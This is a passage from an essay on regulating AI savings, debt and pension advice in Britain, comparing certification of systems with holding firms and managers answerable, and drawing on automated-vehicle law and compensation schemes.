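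This argument is right about some errors. A system that moves £150 too much into savings and causes a £10 overdraft fee has done harm that the firm can find and reverse the same week. But compensation depends on several of the doubtful premises discussed above. The client has to discover the error, so the woman who saved too little from the age of 30 gets nothing if she never suspects the advice. Somebody also has to agree that it was an error, which is hard when the dispute is about values. The refused borrower has no obvious loss to claim for, and users of a general-purpose chatbot may have no firm to claim against.

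The firm must also be able to pay compensation, and correlated errors matter again here. Suppose an advice firm has 10,000 clients who each pay £100 a year, for revenue of £1 million, and unsuitable advice costs a client £2,000 on average. At a 4% error rate, the firm owes 400 clients a total of £800,000, which would devastate its profits but which it could still pay. If the errors are independent, the number of affected clients will stay between about 360 and 440 in nineteen years out of twenty. With a correlation of 0.05, the average is still 400, but the standard deviation rises from about 20 clients to about 440. Hardly anyone would be affected in a good year, but a bad year might affect 1,500 clients, and the firm would owe three years' revenue at once. Insurance helps if the policy covers that many claims from a single fault.

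Some losses also go beyond money. A family that loses its home because an adviser told it to pay its card debt before its mortgage can be compensated two years later, but it has still had to move. Compensation therefore justifies leniency for errors that are small, quick to find and easy to reverse, made by a firm that can afford to pay for them. A regulator can use these conditions to define an operating domain.

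### A draft operating domain

Mills describes customers' permissions for AI agents as bounded and revocable. For a British savings and debt adviser, the limits might look like this. The figures are invented, and a firm would have to justify each one in its safety case.

| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Customers | Employees whose pay has reached a linked account for at least six months and who have missed no rent, mortgage or tax payment in that time |
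| Information | Balances and interest rates less than 24 hours old. The system asks about debts elsewhere and any large expense in the next six months. |
| May do alone | Move up to £200 a month between the customer's current account and instant-access savings, always leaving enough for a month's bills |
| Needs her approval | Extra payments of up to £500 a month on the debt with the highest interest rate |
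| May never do | Take out or combine loans, touch a pension, buy investments, or accept any product with an exit charge |
| Outside the domain | Her pay falls by a fifth, she misses a payment, the data are out of date, or she mentions eviction, serious illness, gambling or pressure from someone else |
| Minimal-risk action | Stop savings transfers and extra payments, keep the minimum debt payments going, tell her, and pass her case to a trained person within one working day |
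| Pause for everyone | The supplier changes the model, or transfers cause missed bills for more than five customers in 10,000 in a week |

A car's minimal-risk action is usually to stop somewhere safe. If a debt adviser stopped everything, a customer could miss a minimum payment and damage her credit record, so its minimal-risk action has to keep part of the system running.

The software can check most of these conditions. It has to ask customers about other debts, and some will forget or lie, so it makes only small, reversible transfers on its own. The extra debt payments are harder to undo, so the customer must approve them, and the cap limits the damage if she approves without reading.

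The limits also have a drawback. If Hannah lived in Britain and had £40,000 in cash and £15,000 of card debt at 22%, she should pay off the debt at once. But the system could pay only £500 extra a month, while the debt cost her about £275 a month in interest. A well-designed system would detect that her needs exceeded its limits and refer her to a person the same day.

Fintech Takes' *Why Self-Driving Money is So Hard* raises a broader objection, that customers get most of the benefits of automation only at Level 5, because below that they still have to pay attention. But a passenger in a Waymo can ignore the road, although the car is at Level 4 and can't leave its service area. She only needs to be free from supervising the car within its domain, even if that domain is small. A savings service that reliably moves £200 a month could offer the same freedom. It would do much less for the advice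 gap, because it leaves out the decisions people most need help with, such as what to do with a pension.

Permission can then come in stages, much as Rayside and colleagues propose. The firm first runs the system on past accounts, including some from a period when interest rates rose sharply. For the next six months the system proposes transfers to real customers and an employee approves each one, while the firm adds some faulty proposals to check that the employee is reading them. After that the system can transfer up to £50 a month without approval, and later £200. A count of faultless transfers shouldn't be enough to advance a stage, because when outcomes are correlated, a large sample provides less evidence than its size suggests. The firm should also have to show results from at least two versions of the model and from difficult months such as December, when people spend more and bills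 are easier to miss.

Monitoring has to extend beyond individual firms. Mills notes that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see a signal too weak to act on. If 20 firms each have 5,000 customers on the same model and an update causes three missed bills per 10,000 customers, a typical firm sees one or two. A firm of that size pauses only at three, so it carries on. A regulator that collected the figures from all 20 firms would see 30 missed bills in the week after the update and could ask whether they had a common cause.

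Pausing a shared model would also affect all 100,000 customers at once. If even 2% of them needed help from a person within one working day, the firms would have to find staff for 2,000 cases. They would need a simple rule-based program that can make the minimum payments without the model, and they should test it before any pause.

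## Should regulators certify the system or hold the firm answerable?

A British firm that built the savings and debt adviser described above could launch it under the firm's existing authorisation, without anyone approving the system, and would be answerable for the results. The alternative is for a regulator or an independent assessor to examine the system first and certify it for particular uses. Bank supervisors already do this for capital models, but the FCA does not want to certify AI systems, and under the EU's AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system.

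Holding the firm answerable works only if someone notices the harm and can show that the firm caused it, and the firm can still pay. Certifying the system helps only if the assessor finds the fault beforehand and the system changes little afterwards.

### Who bears the consequences?

Andrew Lo, the MIT economist who co-wrote *One Size Fits None*, objects that an AI bears no consequences when its advice is bad. A human adviser who ruins a client can lose her licence and her income, which gives her a reason to be careful. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that fines and public criticism have little effect on an algorithm. A client also cannot sue an algorithm. Mills cites the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality.

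The usual answer is that the firm bears the consequences, as a lift's owner does if the lift falls, because the system itself has nothing to lose. Buckley and colleagues also consider making the algorithm pay, by giving it limited legal personality, its own capital and a switch that turns it off when the money runs out. An algorithm with £500,000 of capital and average claims of £2,000 would stop after 250 claims. They doubt that anyone could set the right amount of capital for a system whose limits are vague, and think regulators have cheaper options, such as making firms report losses and ordering them to stop using a harmful system.

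In Britain, regulators can also hold individual executives responsible under the Senior Managers Regime. They can act against an executive for a breach in the area covered by her written statement of responsibilities only if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, expects responsibility for AI to fall mostly on the heads of operations and risk, because the regulators see no need for a separate AI post. But it doubts that a manager who runs lending or complaints could avoid responsibility by blaming the IT department.

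The Consumer Duty requires the firm to design products that meet customers' needs, charge a fair price, communicate clearly enough for customers to make informed decisions, and support them afterwards. The firm therefore can't excuse a confusing recommendation by saying the model wrote it. Complying is harder with an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and Mills warns that one consent at the start may not be enough. The Duty gives customers no right to sue for a breach, so they depend on the FCA and the ombudsman to enforce it.

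American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the SEC does not have to prove that an adviser intended to harm anyone, which is useful when the advice came from software. But in 1979 the Court held that clients suing under the Advisers Act can only cancel the contract and recover their fees, not collect damages. For larger losses, they have to rely on the SEC, state law or arbitration.

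### The case for personal responsibility

Buckley and colleagues argue that outside supervision will usually fail with opaque models, for three reasons. The firm knows far more about its system than the supervisor does. The system's behaviour may change when its data change. The system may also interact with other firms' systems in ways that nobody can see from one firm's records.

A manager inside the firm is better placed to control the system, because she can refuse to buy one that its developer cannot explain, limit what it does, or turn it off. If she knows that the regulator may punish her personally for a failure, she has a strong reason to ask questions early. She then cannot defend herself by saying that nobody understood the model, because that is evidence that she should not have approved it. *Regulating AI in Finance*, by Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, states the principle that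 the manager in charge is responsible for her staff, contractors and IT, including AI.

To support personal accountability, Buckley and colleagues want managers to investigate an AI system before buying it, including gaps and bias in its data, and to be able to explain its functions and limits for as long as the firm uses it. Independent review committees would advise them in some cases. The proposal's greatest strength is probably that it does not require the regulator to understand the model better than the firm does. Mills adds that a firm in a technological race might treat fines as a business expense, and that personal accountability makes this less likely.

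A weakness of holding managers answerable is that they may not want to stop a profitable system. Buckley and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, senior managers struggled to understand the risks of complex products but had little incentive to stop selling them. Schwab's managers similarly had an incentive to keep clients' money in cash. Personal penalties change managers' incentives only if they expect the regulator to impose them. In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive said it would intervene only in "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). A manager could reasonably conclude that ordinary failures carry little personal risk.

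Too much personal risk, however, may lead good managers to avoid AI and leave it to careless ones. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. Buckley and colleagues describe payment software at the Australian bank Westpac that looked fairly harmless but allegedly led to 23 million breaches of money-laundering rules. Making one manager responsible for such software gives her colleagues less reason to watch it, but making all of them responsible may stop useful projects because they fear punishment. Buckley and colleagues suggest combining some collective duties with individual ones.

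### When the supplier changes the model

In his January speech *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) asked what "reasonable steps" look like when a firm relies on a model that updates weekly and contains components the firm does not control. Suppose a pension firm's supplier changes its model, and within three days 40 customers have received advice from the new version to give up a guaranteed income. The manager in charge did not write the model or choose the update, and may not have known about it.

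She could still have insisted on a contract that let the firm keep the old version until it had tested the new one. She could also have sent every pension with a guarantee to a human adviser, or made the software stop after five such recommendations in a day. None of these steps requires her to know how the model works, so she can answer for how much damage it can do even if she cannot predict what it will recommend.

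If the supplier refuses to give notice of changes to the model and the firm cannot detect them, the reasonable step may be not to use the model for pensions. Buckley and colleagues have seen senior people in finance accept assurances from AI developers that they would not accept from other suppliers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA's October examples of good practice cover tools that a third party supplies or embeds in another product. Lewis Silkin reads the examples as confirming that firms cannot outsource responsibility to vendors or language models.

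Careful testing does not always settle whether a manager is personally culpable when a tool fails. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. For 95% of them the decision is the same as before, but the tool fails the other 5% badly. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

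Among 10,000 customers, 500 would suffer serious losses. Whether the firm owes them compensation does not depend on whether the manager who approved the tool was to blame. Whether she is held responsible should depend on what she could have learned beforehand. If the tool had already failed most of the self-employed customers in the pilot, she could have excluded that group. If the failures followed no pattern, approving the tool looks much more reasonable if staff could reverse them within a week than if they were permanent.

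The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to a discussion paper considered existing governance and the Senior Managers Regime sufficient for AI. But by January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Under the October examples, managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and get expert help where they need it, National Law Review reports. But according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the examples leave each firm to judge what is proportionate, so a manager will still have to decide whether 300 test cases are enough.

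### The case for approval first

In *Driverless Finance* (2019), the American law professor Hilary Allen compares the caution over driverless cars with the relative lack of caution over financial algorithms. Her main concern is financial stability. In a financial crisis, people lose jobs, homes and even their lives, often without ever having used the product that caused it. Compensating them afterwards would be hopeless, so she wants regulators to act despite uncertainty and approve financial algorithms before firms use them.

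The firm would give the regulator the relevant information, including stress tests and an analysis of the algorithm's possible effects on the wider financial system. It would not have to prove that the algorithm was safe, which Allen thinks is impossible. The regulator would not need the source code, because it could test how the algorithm behaved. For example, it could simulate a 30% fall in share prices and check whether a robo-adviser sold everything at once. The regulator could also require a circuit breaker that lets someone pause the algorithm in an emergency.

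Allen expects some of the benefit to come before any test, because a firm that knows it must explain a product may simplify it or drop it. She admits that learning algorithms are harder to approve, because even their programmers may not be able to explain them, and she would start with broad principles for these. She also sees that training every algorithm on the same official crisis scenarios could make them behave more alike, which is one of the dangers she wants to prevent. She would keep changing the scenarios to reduce this effect.

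Allen builds on two earlier proposals. Saule Omarova's *License to Deal* (2012) would make financial firms get approval for complex products, and Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) would create a federal agency to approve some algorithms before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three proposals put the burden on the company that wants to sell something new. Allen's tests would suit a regulator worried about a market crash, but they would probably not reveal that Hannah's robo-adviser never asked about her credit card debt, a failure that threatens only her.

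More recently, *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, by Feng and colleagues, proposes an "alignment case" for automated planners at the top of the paper's five-level scale, which would anticipate clients' needs and act largely on their own. This would be the financial counterpart of a vehicle's safety case. The firm would have to show that the system's goals, data and procedures for passing cases to people all put clients' welfare ahead of the firm's revenue. An independent assessor would review the case before wide release. Simpler tools would need much less, with a calculator needing little more than a clear formula and a disclaimer.

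This would address faults that ordinary testing misses, such as the one at Schwab. An assessor of an alignment case would have asked why clients' portfolios held so much cash. Schwab's own analyses contained the answer, but the assessor would have needed access to them. An assessor of financial software would rely on the firm for information, as California's officials relied on Cruise. If the firm also chose and paid the assessor, the assessor would have a reason not to challenge it.

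### What goes wrong with certificates

Buckley and colleagues consider licensing and reject it as costly, slow and soon out of date. Suppose an assessment takes eight weeks and the supplier releases a new version every four. By the time a version is certified, the supplier has released two newer ones, and the firm must use an old model or an uncertified one. Upstart faced a mild form of this problem and gave up its no-action letter rather than wait for the CFPB. Buckley and colleagues also argue that a system that keeps learning will never match the version the authority examined. This is true, but many firms rent models that stay fixed until the supplier replaces them, and those are easier to certify.

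A regulator could approve some changes in advance. Feng and colleagues point to the American rules for medical software, which let a developer agree a plan for later changes when it first applies. A pension firm's plan might let it adopt a new version without further approval if the version misses no guaranteed incomes in 300 test cases that include them, and if staff can restore the old version within an hour. This would be much faster than a new assessment, but 300 faultless cases still allow for a true error rate of up to about 1%. The supplier might also learn the test cases and train its model on them, so the assessor would have to keep some secret.

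Certification can also shift some of the blame for failures to the regulator. London Capital & Finance, a British firm that collapsed in 2019, advertised its FCA authorisation while selling bonds that the FCA did not regulate. About 11,600 people had invested £237 million in them. An independent inquiry criticised the FCA's supervision, and the government compensated many of the investors with public money. A firm with a certificate for small savings transfers might display it next to a pension chatbot that nobody had assessed. If the chatbot then failed, customers would blame the regulator as well as the firm. A regulator that expects this may approve very little, or hesitate to withdraw a certificate because doing so looks like admitting a mistake.

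Certification would also cost small firms more per customer. If an assessment costs £200,000, a firm with 800,000 customers pays 25p for each and a firm with 4,000 pays £50. Small firms would do better if the supplier got one certificate for a complete advice system that they could all use, but then any fault in the system would affect them all. Holding managers personally responsible also puts small firms at a disadvantage, because their managers have to investigate the models they buy with fewer experts to help them and less power to demand answers from the supplier.

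### One lost guarantee

Suppose one of the 58-year-old woman's three old pensions is worth £28,000 and guarantees her an annuity rate of 11% when she turns 60. It would pay her £3,080 a year for life, compared with £1,960 from an ordinary annuity at 7%. She follows a recommendation to merge all three pensions and loses the guarantee. Ignoring investment growth, she would need £44,000 to buy the same income at 7%, so the mistake costs her £16,000. She discovers it two years later, when she asks for her income.

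If the recommendation came from an authorised firm's AI, she complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If it rejects her complaint, she has six months to take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable and does not need to know how the model works. The firm should have asked about guarantees, and its records will show whether it did. If she accepts the ombudsman's decision, the firm has to pay. For recent advice, the ombudsman could award up to £445,000 in the year to March 2026, and the limit rises with inflation.

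If the firm has failed, she can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which other financial firms fund through a levy. For bad advice from firms that failed since April 2019, the scheme has paid up to £85,000 per person per firm. That is enough to cover her loss, but it would not fully cover a £150,000 loss from giving up a large defined benefit pension.

If she had got the same recommendation from a general-purpose chatbot whose maker is not authorised, the ombudsman could not take her complaint and the compensation scheme would not cover her. She might have trouble proving what the chatbot told her if she had deleted the conversation. She could sue the company for failing to take reasonable care, but Mills notes the Law Commission's finding that consumer protection law works better in some contexts than others. She would also risk legal costs over a £16,000 loss.

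British law can also release a customer from a contract with an authorised provider if unlawful advice from someone else led to it. In *Adams v Options* (2021), a lorry driver used this rule to undo a pension contract after an unauthorised introducer had persuaded him to transfer his savings. In theory, a customer who followed a chatbot's advice could use the same rule, but she would first have to show that the chatbot's maker was giving investment advice by way of business, and the law on that point is unsettled. A court can also uphold the contract if the pension provider did not know about the unlawful advice, and a provider seldom knows which of its new customers asked a chatbot first.

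| Where the recommendation came from | Small pension, £16,000 loss | Large defined benefit pension, £150,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised firm, still trading | £16,000 from the firm | £150,000 from the firm |
| Authorised firm, failed | £16,000 from the scheme | £85,000 from the scheme |
| Unauthorised chatbot | Nothing, unless she sues and wins | The transfer should not go ahead on the chatbot's advice alone |

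The last entry reflects an existing legal check. When a pension has guarantees worth more than £30,000, the scheme must confirm that the member has taken advice from an authorised adviser before it releases the money. For a defined benefit pension, a qualified specialist must give or check that advice. The check makes someone answerable, though it did not prevent the poor transfer advice that the FCA found in 2019. The woman's £28,000 pension is just below the threshold.

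A certificate could have prevented her loss if the assessor had tested for guarantees. It would not by itself have paid her anything afterwards.

### Late harm and firms that can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell set out a general way to choose between these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Making firms pay for harm works well when they know more about the risk than the regulator does, and it costs little to run because nobody has to act until something goes wrong. Rules set in advance work better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims would probably never claim compensation.

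AI advice scores badly on the last two points. Consider a firm with £500,000 of capital and no insurance, whose new system has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost customers £10 million. The expected harm is £500,000, but the firm can lose at most its capital, so its own expected loss is £25,000. Testing that would remove the fault costs £100,000, so it is worth doing, but a firm that considered only its own money would skip it. Most of the loss would fall on the compensation scheme, which the firm's competitors fund, and on customers whose losses exceed the scheme's limit. Advisers have to hold insurance or extra capital, which narrows this gap, but the losses from one fault in a shared model could exceed a small firm's cover.

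Time limits on complaints also protect the firm. A customer generally has six years from the advice to complain to the ombudsman, or three years from when she knew or should have known she had reason to complain, whichever is later. The 30-year-old whose system told her to save too little might not find out until she is 67. In 2025 the Treasury proposed an absolute limit of ten years, with possible exceptions for some long-term products. Unless pension advice were an exception, she would be 27 years too late. The manager responsible at the firm would almost certainly have retired by then, so the threat of a personal penalty would have done little to protect her either.

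These are the strongest reasons for examining a system in advance, though they matter little when errors are small and easy to refund, such as a wrong overdraft fee. Approval is much more useful for long-term pension advice and for a system that thousands of customers across many firms will use at once.

### What the vehicle law adds

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act combines approval of driverless vehicles with a change in who is responsible for how they drive. Once the relevant parts are in force, police will not be able to prosecute the person in the driver's seat for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds. That person must still take over when the car gives proper warning, and keeps other duties such as insuring it. The government can instead penalise the company responsible for the car's driving. The company also commits an offence if it gives false safety information.

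Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person. The victim does not have to find the fault in the software or prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible. It can pay owners less if they failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

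Approval therefore gives the user something a certificate alone would not. In an ordinary car with driver assistance, the driver remains responsible for every mistake. The equivalent for the savings and debt adviser might look like this.

| Vehicle law | Savings and debt adviser |
|---|---|
| The government authorises the car to drive itself in stated conditions. | The regulator authorises the system to move money within stated limits. |
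| Police cannot prosecute the user for how the car drives. | The firm cannot refuse compensation because the customer pressed "approve". |
| The user must respond to a warning to take over. | The customer must answer questions about her debts honestly and respond when the system asks her to decide. |
| The insurer pays the victim, then claims from whoever was responsible. | The insurer pays the customer, then claims from the firm or the model's supplier. |

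The second row would matter most at the approver level, where a firm might otherwise argue that the customer accepted the risk by approving a recommendation she did not understand.

Finance has a precedent for making firms compensate customers without proof of negligence. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. But a fraudulent payment is easy to identify once someone has reported it. Bad advice is harder to identify from a loss, because investments can fall in value even after good advice. An insurer that paid for every loss would therefore also be covering ordinary market falls.

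Customers could therefore receive payment without proof of negligence only for listed faults, which could include moving more than the agreed limit, paying the wrong account, or missing a guarantee recorded in the customer's documents. If four customers in 10,000 suffered such a fault each year and lost £1,500 on average, claims would cost 60p per customer. A bad update could make one year far more expensive, so the insurer would have its own reason to ask how the firm tests updates. Disputes about judgment, such as whether the woman should have helped her daughter buy a flat, would still go to the ombudsman.

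The part of the vehicle law that makes one company responsible for the whole driving system is harder to copy. That company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, which controls the updates, whereas an advice firm that rents a language model does not control the model's updates. Parliament could make the supplier answerable too, but a supplier that earns a fraction of a penny from each answer might refuse to let anyone use its model for pensions. Mills describes an existing power to bring critical suppliers under direct oversight, and the Treasury Committee wants the regulators to use it for the major AI and cloud companies. The power is meant to prevent a supplier's failure from disrupting the financial system, so a model that stayed online all year but missed one guarantee in every hundred would probably not trigger it.

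For now the authorised firm would have to answer for the supplier's mistakes as well as its own. It could do so if its contract let it keep using a tested version, gave it notice of changes and let it recover some of the cost when the supplier was at fault. A large bank may be able to negotiate those terms. A small advice firm unable to negotiate them might need to buy a complete system from a company willing to be the authorised entity itself.
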